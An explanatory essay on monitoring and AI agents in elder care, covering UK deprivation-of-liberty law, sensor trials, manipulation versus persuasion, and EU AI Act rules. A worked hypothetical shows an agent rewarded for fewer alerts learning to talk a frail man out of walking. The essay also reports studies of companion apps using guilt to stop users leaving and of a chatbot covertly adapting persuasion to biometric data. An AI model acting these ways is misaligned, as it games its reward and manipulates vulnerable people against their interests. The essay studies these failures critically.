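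Conversational AI can have the same effect on speech. Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate cognitive impairment, and relied on doctors and relatives to describe how 14 others used such systems. People who see a recording notice may say less, as one 65-year-old man in the study did: "I don't dare to say everything." The notice was honest, and he was right to be careful, but a system that gathers information about his health from conversation will miss whatever he holds back.

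Some changes in behaviour are welcome. An older woman may walk more because a watch counts her steps, and be glad of it. Her family can ask whether she would keep the new habit if nobody were monitoring her. They will also find it easier to spot unwelcome changes if they write down her usual bedtime, outings and naps before switching on any sensors. The software's baseline begins only after she knows about the sensors, when she may already have changed her routine.

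Alerts can also lead to confinement. If a record shows a woman trying the front door every evening, her family may decide that she needs a stronger lock or a place in a care home, even though she did the same for years before she was monitored. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and the few safety-related moves into care in the ATTILA trial are not enough to establish it.

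Some AI tools restrict users through their settings. A man of 60 with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that when he tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required a second person to confirm the change by face recognition. Another man's system prompted him to show its advice to his daughter, with an instruction not to decide by himself. One woman's son had chosen some of her settings. Some health apps could send abnormal readings directly to caregivers as well as to the user.

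Doctors in the study valued these controls because they made a named human responsible. They may be right in the case of someone who can no longer follow what the system is doing. But almost all the participants with mild impairment felt some tension between the protections and their independence. Designers can match the control to the possible harm. A change to a medicine dose may need a second person, but a man who wants his reminder at nine instead of eight should be able to have it. The locks on safety settings recommended earlier are different because they are meant to stop other people from overriding him.

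Function creep is less visible when it happens inside the care service. Staff can install a bed sensor to help a woman reach the toilet, then later use its data to justify giving her a sedative or cutting an evening visit because she "sleeps well". The same data might equally show that she needs more help. The service should ask her first in either case, because both are new uses of the data.

### What the UK Supreme Court changed

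For twelve years, the legal test in the United Kingdom was fairly close to Pettit's question. In the 2014 case *Cheshire West*, the Supreme Court held that people who lacked the capacity to decide their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they seemed content. Lady Hale explained that "a gilded cage is still a cage" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *The Discipline of Reasons*).

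Anyone who met this "acid test" was entitled to safeguards. In English care homes and hospitals, these included independent assessors, a representative and a route to a court. Walker (2026), in *Rule of law*, reports 13,000 cases in England in the year before the ruling, ten times as many in the year after, and 364,900 applications in 2024-25.

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. The Attorney General had asked only whether a proposed code of practice would breach Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted the code to allow people who lack capacity to consent to their care arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. Mere acquiescence would not be enough.

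A deprivation of liberty under Article 5 has three elements: confinement to a restricted space for a significant period, a lack of valid consent, and some state responsibility. The judges found that the minister could issue the code and that *Cheshire West* had misread the European case law in six ways.

- The acid test was not enough by itself. The European Court of Human Rights weighs the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and no single factor decides the matter.
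- A person's compliance or lack of objection can help to show that they are not confined.
- The setting matters, because restrictions in someone's own home may be part of a fairly normal life.
- Some people cannot leave because of their own condition, and nobody else is stopping them.
- The purpose of a restriction is relevant, though not decisive.
- Lacking legal capacity is different from being unable to consent. People can give or withhold valid consent if they are aware enough of their situation to know, and communicate, whether they are happy with it.

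For difficult cases, the judges recommended comparing the person's situation with the clearest example of lost liberty, being locked in a prison cell. If there is serious doubt about what someone feels, nobody should infer consent.

*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains why the judges chose to act now. They thought the old test had caused practical difficulties and unjust costs. Public authorities also could not have asked the European Court to correct the error, because they have no right of appeal to it. The judges understood why their predecessors wanted regular independent reviews for vulnerable people, but did not think this justified stretching the meaning of deprivation of liberty. They also thought it wrong to disregard the views of everyone who lacks capacity just because some cannot express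 any.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces a passage in which the judges list electronic monitoring among the measures that carers could overuse, misuse or abuse, even in someone's own home. The judges describe locking a care home's doors as a fairly limited restriction when it is done to keep residents who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street. For someone who lives at home as they wish, a deprivation of liberty would take something more severe, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion. If the circumstances otherwise amount to detention, a person's objection will usually point to a deprivation of liberty. Compliance may count for less if sedatives could be suppressing objections.

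Three disability charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had opposed this outcome in court. They pointed out that the case did not involve a specific person whose circumstances the judges could examine. They also argued that the European rulings on consent concerned people who had lost legal capacity for all decisions, for example under guardianship, and did not cover someone whom an assessor had found unable to make this particular choice.

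Their public response, Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*, warns that the ruling removes independent checks, advocacy and automatic legal aid from people who need them most. Passive people may now count as consenting, even if they are sedated or have never known a less restricted life. The charities give the example of an older person with advanced dementia living at home under heavy physical and chemical restraint, with no outside checks. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told Walker that people might also appear to consent because they depend on their carers and fear saying what they want.

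The charities' statement makes the ruling sound somewhat harsher than it is, since the judges did address sedation and doubtful consent. The government's first guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff not to assume that compliance is consent, and to watch for fear, pressure and the wish not to be a burden. Doubtful cases should still go to the local authority or the court, but the staff who run the placement are often the first to decide whether a case is doubtful.

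This is Wells's main criticism. Outside assessors used to visit because of the restrictions themselves, and could then discover that someone who looked content had given up. Under the new approach, an assessor may never visit someone who looks content. Wells doesn't discuss Pettit, but he too objects to power that nobody has to justify. Monitoring strengthens this objection, because a woman can't object to a pad under her mattress if she has forgotten it's there. Meng and colleagues found that conflicts over control become less visible as impairment progresses, since people are less able to notice or resist.

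Early cases suggest that much now depends on whether the person objects. *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* concerned a person with one-to-one support day and night, locked outside doors, a locked garden gate and restricted windows. Cornerstone Barristers' *One of the first reported judgments* (2026) reports that the judge found AR was not confined. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes BW, a young woman who has her own flat, holds the key and can keep staff out except in an emergency. She objects as loudly and often as her condition allows, and her judge regarded her as a clear example of someone who needs the state's safeguards.

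Objection probably isn't the whole difference between those two cases, since judges have to weigh everything. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes another case as the first reported ruling on someone already under a care-home authorisation. The judge placed the recent decisions on a spectrum, from people happy with a placement to people who strongly objected. He treated the repeated objections of TW, the resident in this case, as an important difference from AR's case.

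Care homes should record objections carefully, including those that staff find inconvenient. The government's guidance lists attempts to leave and pushing staff away as possible signs of objection. If a log shows that a woman tries the front door every evening, it may be evidence that she objects to living there, and the home should show it to the local authority before fitting a stronger lock.

A restriction can be unacceptable even if it doesn't deprive someone of their liberty. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires decisions made for a person who lacks capacity to be in that person's best interests. Anyone who restrains the person must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to them, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

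### How American and Dutch rules treat monitoring

American nursing-home inspectors follow guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the homes. The agency describes a physical restraint as something attached to or next to the body that restricts movement and that the resident can't easily remove. It warns that an audible alarm may have the same effect if the resident is afraid to move in case she sets it off, and it lists lost dignity, disturbed sleep, incontinence and reduced mobility as possible results.

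This directs inspectors to consider how an alarm affects a resident, though it doesn't ban alarms. It could cover a woman who lies rigid all night, even if she has never objected. Its weakness is its focus on sound. A silent pad that pages a worker can also teach a resident not to get up, if someone always comes and puts her back.

The Dutch Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, covers monitoring by listing supervision of the person among the kinds of care that become involuntary if the person or their representative objects. A provider may then go ahead only to prevent serious harm, and only if nothing less intrusive would work. Professionals from more than one discipline must discuss the plan, set an end date and look for ways to stop the supervision.

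For people who can't decide for themselves, the Act requires these steps for certain measures, including those that restrict movement, even when nobody objects. Sensors that only observe are not among those measures. So the Dutch rules, like the American and British ones, may not cover a device that the resident has never noticed. A home that wants to treat residents well has to review such devices even when the law doesn't require it.

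### When sensors replace staff

Staff shortages make it tempting to let sensors do the work of people. Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues cite Dutch government documents suggesting that one in three employees would have to work in health care by 2060 to meet demand. Few countries could manage that, so sensors will probably have to do some of the work.

Since 2024, Japan's staffing rules have allowed certain residential homes that use monitoring sensors and other technology to employ 0.9 care or nursing workers for every three residents who need care, instead of one. In a home with 60 such residents, this means 18 full-time posts instead of 20. An earlier change lets some nursing homes average 1.6 workers at night instead of two if every resident has a monitoring device. Homes must first try the arrangement for at least three months and check its effects on care and staff workload.

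The closest evidence on effects is fairly encouraging. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) used surveys of Japanese homes and found that homes with robots tended to employ more care workers and keep them longer. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. Homes with robots also tended to use restraints less and have fewer pressure ulcers. But better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, and the surveys came before the 2024 rule, so they don't cover what happens when homes add technology and then remove a tenth of the required staff.

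A worker who looks in at night to check that someone is breathing may also notice that the water jug is empty or that a woman is lying awake and frightened. One nurse told Niemeijer that the technology couldn't show whether a bed rail was up. Some residents in the Dutch fieldwork resisted the technology partly because they missed the company.

American rules forbid restraints for the convenience of staff. Federal guidance counts an action as convenience if it changes a resident's behaviour so that she needs less effort or care, and is not in her best interest. A manager could apply the same standard to sensors. If a resident sleeps better because nobody opens her door at three in the morning, the home can reasonably stop that check. If she has stopped asking for anything because nobody comes unless an alarm sounds, the reduction in staff work is not in her best interest. To find out which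 is happening, the home should compare the time staff spend with each resident, apart from answering alerts, before and after it installs the system.

### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves that monitoring has become control. Each has innocent explanations, so the last column suggests what to find out.

| What someone may notice | Possible innocent reason | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
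| She hurries out of the bathroom or has stopped napping | She feels better, or is ill | What she thinks will happen if she takes longer |
| Staff take him back to bed after most alerts | He is lost or tired | What he got up to do, and whether he got to do it |
| A lock, bed rail or sedative follows a run of alerts | The danger is new | Whether the behaviour is new, or only the record of it |
| Staff or relatives visit less | She wanted more privacy | How much unprompted company she has each week |
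| She covers, unplugs or hides the device | It is hot, bright or in the way | Whether she objects when someone fixes the discomfort |
| Staff use the readings to judge her care package | Her needs have changed | Whether she agreed to this use |
| Nobody knows who can switch the system off | The manager has just left | Who can do it tonight, and whether she can ask them |

One of the most worrying patterns is a system that adds restrictions but never removes them. It should be possible to lift a restriction after a good month if one can be imposed after a bad week. A reviewer can check for this by counting the restrictions added and removed in a year of care notes.

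### Scaling back

The family or care home should agree on an end date before the system starts. Monitoring then stops on that date unless somebody makes a case for keeping it, which is safer than leaving it on until somebody objects. Whoever approves a renewal should not receive the alerts, sell the system or save money from it. An advocate, a community nurse or a relative with no access to the app could approve renewals.

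For the man who walks at night, a six-week trial of a bed sensor might be enough. Before it starts, staff would spend two weeks noting how he sleeps, how he walks and how he seems during the day. If he then gets up an average of 3.5 times a night, the sensor will produce 147 alerts during the trial. Staff would write down what they did after each alert and what changed for him.

Suppose 35 alerts led to help he wanted, usually with the toilet, 80 led to visits when he was fine, and 32 led to a worker taking him back to bed although he wanted to stay up. A longer delay before the alert might prevent some of the 80 needless visits. To avoid taking him back to bed against his wishes, staff may need a different instruction, such as to walk with him or leave him a light and a chair. If most of the useful alerts came at about two and five o'clock, a worker could offer him help at those times without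 a sensor.

Niemeijer ends his slides with a checklist that suits this review. It covers the device's expected benefit, its effects on the person's freedom, privacy and care, whether it is intrusive or stigmatising, how staff can explain it, and what the user thinks of it. The user should answer that last question, through words or behaviour, before anyone else gives an opinion.

The next step is to compare his life with and without the sensor. Staff could divide eight weeks into two-week blocks, with the sensor on for half of them, and toss a coin to decide whether to start with it on or off. When it is off, they would offer help at his usual times. Day staff who don't know whether the sensor is on could rate how rested and settled he seems, so that anyone's hopes are less likely to influence the result.

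Falls are too rare to be a good measure for this comparison. Someone who falls 1.7 times a year will have about 0.13 falls in four weeks, so a month without one is almost no evidence. Even a home with 100 such residents would expect only 13 falls in four weeks, and two such periods would have to differ by about ten falls before chance became an unlikely explanation. Sleep, distress, trips to the toilet, time on his feet and hours of staff time will show a difference much sooner.

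Some alerts are too important to switch off for a test. If a woman has twice walked out into the snow, her family can compare narrower settings instead, such as a door alert that works only between ten at night and six in the morning. They should also avoid "off" weeks when she is ill, has just changed her medicines or has no one nearby to respond.

Everyone should agree on the stopping rule before they see any results. For this man, the rule might be to remove the sensor if he objects on two separate days, if fewer than one alert in ten leads to help he wants, or if he is neither better rested nor more settled with it on. In the invented trial, about one alert in four was useful, so the sensor would meet the alert threshold but could still be removed for either of the other two reasons.

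If the resident falls during a week when the sensor is off, people will be frightened, and somebody will probably want it back on at once. Before agreeing, staff should work out whether an alert would have brought anyone to him in time. If not, the fall is a reason to look at his shoes, his medicines and the floor. Once the monitoring ends, the home should delete the readings it has no duty to keep. It should also take the pad out from under the mattress, because someone could easily switch it on again without asking him.

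## Keeping advice and persuasion from becoming manipulation

A talking agent could keep a care home resident in his chair with a well-timed sentence, without a lock or a bed rail. The same agent might also help him by reminding him to take his walking frame. A visitor can see a locked door, but to tell whether the agent is helping or manipulating him, the visitor would have to know what it says, when and why.

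### Five kinds of influence

Suppose an agent is meant to help an 82-year-old man walk more after a hip operation. It could try to influence him in any of these ways.

| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives him a fact and leaves the rest to him | "You walked about half as much this week as last week." |
| Reminding | Brings back an intention he already had | "It's three o'clock. You wanted to go out at three." |
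| Persuading | Offers reasons he can weigh and reject | "Walking keeps your legs strong enough for the stairs, and you want to go on sleeping upstairs." |
| Manipulating | Works through a weakness without his noticing | The agent waits until his readings suggest he is lonely, then hints that his daughter rings more often when he has been out |
| Coercing | Leaves him no acceptable alternative | The television stays off until he has walked |

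*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are both open by comparison, so even someone who is coerced knows what is happening and can be angry about it.

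Deception is a form of manipulation because a false belief steers people without their knowledge. Some nudges are manipulative too. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, while a nutrition label is not. They add that a greater benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, so showing that a practice is manipulative isn't enough to decide whether a care service may use it.

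The definition is harder to apply to an agent that learns by trial and error. It may learn that the man agrees more readily when he is lonely, and exploit this without anyone having intended it to. On a strict reading, that isn't manipulation. But the effect on him is the same, and a provider that could have found the pattern and stopped it has little excuse for not doing so.

Open guilt-tripping is also hard to classify, as when a device tells a resident that his daughter will be upset if he gets up again. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-tripping is a failed attempt at the hidden kind, since people who notice the tactic can allow for it. But a resident with dementia may not notice it, even when it is obvious to someone else in the room. Some philosophers don't think manipulation has to be hidden. They think a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether the other person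 ends up with good reasons. By that standard, the message is manipulative even if the resident sees through it. On either view, a care agent shouldn't use guilt-tripping.

### Comforting falsehoods

*Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, describes a confused woman who had dressed to go out and wanted to leave her nursing home. She asked where her husband was. A staff member told her he was at the cottage with their son, though her husband had died several years earlier.

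This was manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, because it was meant to change what she did through a false belief she couldn't check. It may still have been the kindest option. If she had been told the truth, she could have experienced the news of his death as if for the first time, and she might have asked again an hour later. Staff in the study also said they felt forced to lie when relatives had already hidden the truth.

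Such lies are common. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) recorded 250 in 338 hours on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. The study counted anything short of the whole truth, so the total includes calling a former ship's officer "Boss" because he believed he was still an officer. "Blatant" lies were the largest category, and none of them were in anyone's care plan.

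Patients' reactions depended more on the speaker's manner and motive than on the words. One patient calling for their mother settled when a healthcare assistant said warmly that she was at home. Another spat out her painkillers after an irritated nurse insisted that her daughter had ordered them. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on the wards and judged motives and reactions partly by watching, so these are informed impressions. They also cover only the few minutes after each exchange, so they can't show how months of lies affect someone's trust.

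*Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia* presents the case against even well-meant deception. Such deception can reinforce the idea that people with dementia can't handle the truth or take part in meaningful conversation, and so exclude them further from social life. Murray and colleagues discuss a Mental Health Foundation inquiry that took the middle position of starting from the truth and lying only as a last resort.

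Care agents should follow a stricter rule and not make up falsehoods at all. A worker can watch the woman's face, change course if the story upsets her, and explain her decision to a colleague afterwards. An agent could repeat the cottage story 40 times in a night, and staff would see only that the night had been quiet. The agent could instead acknowledge that she misses her husband, invite her to talk about him, and call someone to sit with her. If she had asked, while she still had capacity, to be told that he was at the cottage, staff would have a good reason to tell her so. Even then, the story would be better coming from a person who can see how she takes it.

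### How bodily data could strengthen influence

A good salesman notices when a customer is tired. A monitoring system could do something similar all day, in five steps.

1. It infers a state. A fast pulse and a restless evening suggest that a woman is upset.
2. It chooses the moment, such as the hour when she most often says yes.
3. It chooses the message, perhaps a soothing one instead of a factual one.
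4. It measures the response, such as whether she sat down, bought something or kept talking.
5. It adjusts, so that whatever worked becomes more likely next time.

Software is poor at inferring inner states, as the results on sleep stages and agitation showed, but this protects her less than it seems to. The system needs only to find that she agrees more often when her evening readings look a certain way, and the last two steps can detect this even if the first step mislabels her loneliness.

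In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the third step. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40, each wearing a virtual-reality headset, had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received data on changes in the person's pulse and pupil size, and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

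While they didn't know, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations that could be scored, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with the data and 12 of 46 without. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, which may partly explain the difference.

The study is small and tested the data and instructions together, so it can't show that the readings themselves persuaded people. But the results after disclosure are a warning, because people who knew about the sensing rated the chatbot as less persuasive, yet there was no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. The gap between the two versions also shrank to 0.33 points. Disclosure always came at the halfway point, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings. One participant who knew about the signals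 said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

Research on whether other kinds of personal data make AI more persuasive is mixed. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong general argument. A company might therefore gain less from profiling than it hopes, at least in a single conversation.

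*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) tested one-minute breathing or attention exercises in two trials with 110 people in all. A heart sensor triggered some prompts when the variation between heartbeats stayed unusually low for the person's level of movement, and other prompts came at random. Stress fell slightly after the exercises, with no clear difference between the two kinds of prompt. The variation between heartbeats rose more after breathing exercises triggered by the sensor than after those prompted at random.

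The participants were 23 on average, and they had agreed to an exercise for their own benefit. No published study appears to have tested persuasion timed by physiological data in older people. Nobody knows whether loneliness or forgetfulness would make them more susceptible to it, or whether long experience with sales talk would make them less so.

### What health prompts have already learned

Systems that learn when and how to prompt people are much more developed. Most use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to favour those that produce the highest score, called the reward.

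*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, PEARL. It randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to receive no extra messages, random messages, messages matched to their answers to an initial survey, or messages chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm chose from six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual number.

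After a month, people who got the learned messages were walking 296 more steps a day than those who got none, and 218 more than those who got random messages. In the second month, they walked 210 more steps a day than those who got none, a difference of about 4% of what participants had walked before the trial. They also walked 147 more than those who got random messages, but that difference could be due to chance. So the messages probably got people walking slightly more, but it is less certain that learning was still adding much by the end. The analysis left out over 40% of participants, and Google, which owns Fitbit, employed most of the researchers.

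Smaller trials have found larger effects. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 24-week trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% with messages chosen by reinforcement learning, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports on 60 people with diabetes. Messages chosen by reinforcement learning raised the share of their medicine that they took by 13.6 percentage points (interval 1.7 to 27.1), but the comparison group received no messages, so ordinary reminders might have done as well.

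These trials provide little evidence about people in their eighties. PEARL excluded anyone over 60, and the average age in the diabetes and depression trial was 49. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a review of 14 studies of people with chronic diseases, found early signs of benefit in three randomised trials. It also found that researchers reported inconsistently on how people engaged with the prompts.

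That gap matters because an algorithm can learn to send messages so often that they become a nuisance. In the trial by Aguilera and colleagues, sending nothing was one of the options. People received no motivational message 24% of the time when messages were chosen at random, but only 9% of the time when the learning algorithm chose them. The algorithm was designed to raise the next day's step count, so there was no obvious reason for it to skip a message.

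*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that these rewards are often short-term stand-ins for health, and that someone who doesn't respond may have given up on the system. It recommends that researchers report limits on burden as part of the prompting policy, not hide them as a technical detail. A care home should ask for the same information, starting with the maximum number of prompts a day.

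### How an agent could learn to discourage walking

Suppose a home gives an agent one goal, to reduce alerts. A resident walks six times a day, and 5% of his walks lead to an alert, usually because he has stumbled or gone somewhere unexpected. When the resident seems about to get up, the agent can choose among four approaches. The numbers are invented.

| Approach | Walks a day | Alerts per 100 walks | Alerts a day | Score if each walk earns 0.05 |
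|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 6 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| "Your frame is on your left." | 6 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| "You look tired. Why not sit a bit longer?" | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "Up you get!" every hour | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | -0.10 |

The agent tries each approach for a while and settles on the third, which cuts alerts by two-thirds by keeping the man in his chair, though nobody told it to do that. If it can also monitor his pulse, it may learn when he is easiest to talk out of a walk.

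The harm doesn't correct itself either. Each walk becomes riskier as he loses strength, but even if 8% of his walks led to alerts, two walks a day would produce only 0.16 alerts a day, and the agent would still choose this over helping him find his frame. The frame message would score better only once the risk passed 12% per walk, and by then he might hardly be able to walk.

One remedy is to reward walking as well. In the last column, each walk adds 0.05 points and each alert subtracts one, so the frame message scores highest. But the result depends on how many points a walk adds. Below 0.035, the agent goes back to keeping him seated. Above 0.09, it starts ordering him out of his chair every hour. A manager couldn't be expected to guess the right value for each resident, especially since it would change with his health, even when he caught a cold.

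A constraint is safer. The home could tell the agent to reduce alerts only in ways that keep his walking within 10% of his usual amount. If he usually takes six walks a day, his average can't fall below 5.4. That rules out the third approach, and the frame message has the fewest alerts of those that remain. Staff would suspend the rule when he was ill. They should base his usual amount on data from before the agent started, or the agent could lower his baseline a little each month.

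The home should also approve the list of messages in advance, and leave out any that discourage the resident from moving. Otherwise the agent may find another way to reduce alerts, such as suggesting that he leave his pendant in the drawer. It would be better still not to reward the agent for fewer alerts at all. Staff want fewer *needless* alerts, and they can achieve that by changing the sensor settings, without influencing the resident.

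Rewarding family satisfaction would bring back the problem of agents that yield to whatever a relative asks for.

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

A companion app's business model can create a similar problem. If the company earns more when people stay longer, it loses potential income when a conversation ends.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. A language model posing as a user chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, a teasing hint or a refusal to let go. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras, never used such a tactic. One app is not enough to prove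 that the business model explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

These tactics keep people talking longer. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot simply said goodbye back, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of these chats, three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it even when the chatbot was not.

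Guilt had no measurable effect, but the participants were 42 years old on average and had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A widow who has talked to the same device every evening for a year might find it much harder to leave when it says "I exist solely for you", though we can't tell from this experiment whether she would.

Families can test a companion device themselves before giving it to someone by saying goodbye to it ten times, on different days and after both cheerful and sad conversations. If it pleads with them to stay even once, they should choose another product.

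### How far older people would let an agent go

Chang and colleagues interviewed healthy older people, people with memory problems and their relatives. In those interviews, the scenes about driving came closest to persuasion. In one, a woman tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off. The agent then adds that she also veered out of her lane and nearly missed a stop sign that week.

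Some participants thought an agent might persuade an older person when family could not. A woman of 73 described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked off about four wing mirrors and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to pass her car. The woman thought her mother-in-law might have taken the news that she should stop driving better from an agent, because it would be "like a stranger" and spare her embarrassment. An 80-year-old saw an agent as objective, unlike a son who might be trying to take away her freedom. But a woman of 71 with memory problems feared that an agent would "rat you out" to her children.

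Healthy participants generally wanted an agent that did only what they told it to, while those with memory problems were more willing to let it step in. The participants were responding to drawings of open interventions, so their answers don't amount to permission for hidden ones.

When people believe an agent is objective, whoever controls it also gains extra influence over them. If the son chose the agent's settings, his mother may accept advice from it that she would have questioned if it had come from him. An agent that brings up her driving should therefore tell her who asked it to.

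For Löbe and Petersen's (2025) *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, researchers in Germany interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in 2021 and 2022. The researchers described a camera system that detects early signs of emotions such as aggression, alerts a carer and suggests how to respond, without sending any pictures. Most interviewees objected to it, although they generally liked the idea of a GPS bracelet.

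The participants disliked the constant watching, but many thought that people with dementia have a right to be angry as long as they put nobody in danger. One carer compared calming someone at the first sign of temper to keeping them on drugs, and said "aggression is just part of life, too". Another said she would welcome a warning, because an argument with her husband stayed with her long after it ended. Both have a point, and a system could help the second carer without overriding the first carer's objection if it helped her understand what had upset her husband. Most of the people with dementia were at an early stage and nobody had used the system, so views might change with experience.

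A community centre in Hefei already has a robot that goes further than the imagined camera. Xinhua reports that it analyses older people's facial expressions, eyes and small body movements, combines these with physiological signals, and produces a report on their mental state. The article describes this as screening, gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention who receives the report. The report may do some good if it prompts a counsellor to sit down and ask someone how they are. If it goes to software that selects what the person is told next, it becomes the first step of the loop described above.

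### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI's purpose or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour, and if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For the first ban, the technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

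The second ban fits elder care better because it doesn't depend on a hidden technique. The harm also doesn't have to be intended, and it may build up over time. An agent that talked a frail man out of walking until he could no longer stand might break the law even if its maker had only wanted fewer alerts. But someone would have to prove that the agent exploited his age or disability and that this caused him to lose his strength. A companion that keeps a lonely woman talking for an extra minute and a half would probably not reach the threshold of significant harm. The Act's preamble protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, when it meets medical standards.

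The Act's ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, and has an exception for medical and safety reasons. A care home could therefore use a camera to infer residents' emotions without breaking this ban. Using the same camera to infer the aides' emotions would normally be illegal, because the home is their workplace. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so systems that detect only those fall outside the rules on emotion recognition.

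These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break them up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use a permitted emotion-recognition system must also tell the people exposed to it. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, which brings further duties on testing, records and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A buyer should ask which date the vendor is working to.

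### Safeguards worth having

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to provide and probably the weakest. The headset study suggests that people can know about sensing and still not notice how it changes an argument, and someone with dementia may forget the notice within hours. Stating the reason in the prompt helps more, for example "I'm suggesting a walk now because you've been sitting since noon." A provider shouldn't send a prompt if it would be embarrassed to include the real reason.

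Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals the model received, when it received them and which instructions were active. A care log should also record the goal, the message and what the person did next. An entry might read: "7:10 p.m. Goal: more walking. Data used: steps, pulse. Message 4 of 12. He went out." The log is useful only if somebody reads it, preferably an advocate or a nurse who gains nothing when the person complies. They could look for prompts that cluster when the person is upset, or that continue after the person has said no.

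They also want an off switch that removes both the bodily data and the instructions for using them, without stopping the rest of the service. A provider could use this switch to test the data's influence by turning the data off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how often the person agrees to suggestions. Some increase in agreement with the data on would be harmless, since the data can help time reminders for when the person is awake. But if the person agrees far more often with the data on, even though the reasons given are the same, someone should find out what effect the data are having.

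An agent that looks after someone shouldn't sell them anything, ask them to renew, or earn its maker more when they talk for longer. Banning these commercial goals would remove the motive for the clinging farewells, but it wouldn't have helped the man in the chair, because the home wanted fewer alerts. The provider should also publish everything the agent is rewarded for, and let the monitored person or their representative veto any of it.

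The most useful check is to ask whether the person would object if they were told exactly how a prompt worked. Hardly anyone would mind hearing "We remind you about your tablets after breakfast because that's when you usually take them", but "We suggested you stay in tonight because you give in more easily when you're tired" would bother almost everyone. This check catches tactics that a disclosure notice would miss, and it can be used without first agreeing on what counts as manipulation.

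When staff imagine whether a resident would approve of a prompt, they may picture someone more agreeable than he is, and a resident who worries about being a burden may approve of almost anything. So it is better to ask him. Once a month, a worker could take three prompts from the log, explain them to the resident in plain words and write down his answer. If he can't follow the explanation, someone who knows him well and doesn't benefit from the prompts can answer for him, and staff should stop any prompt that regularly upsets him.
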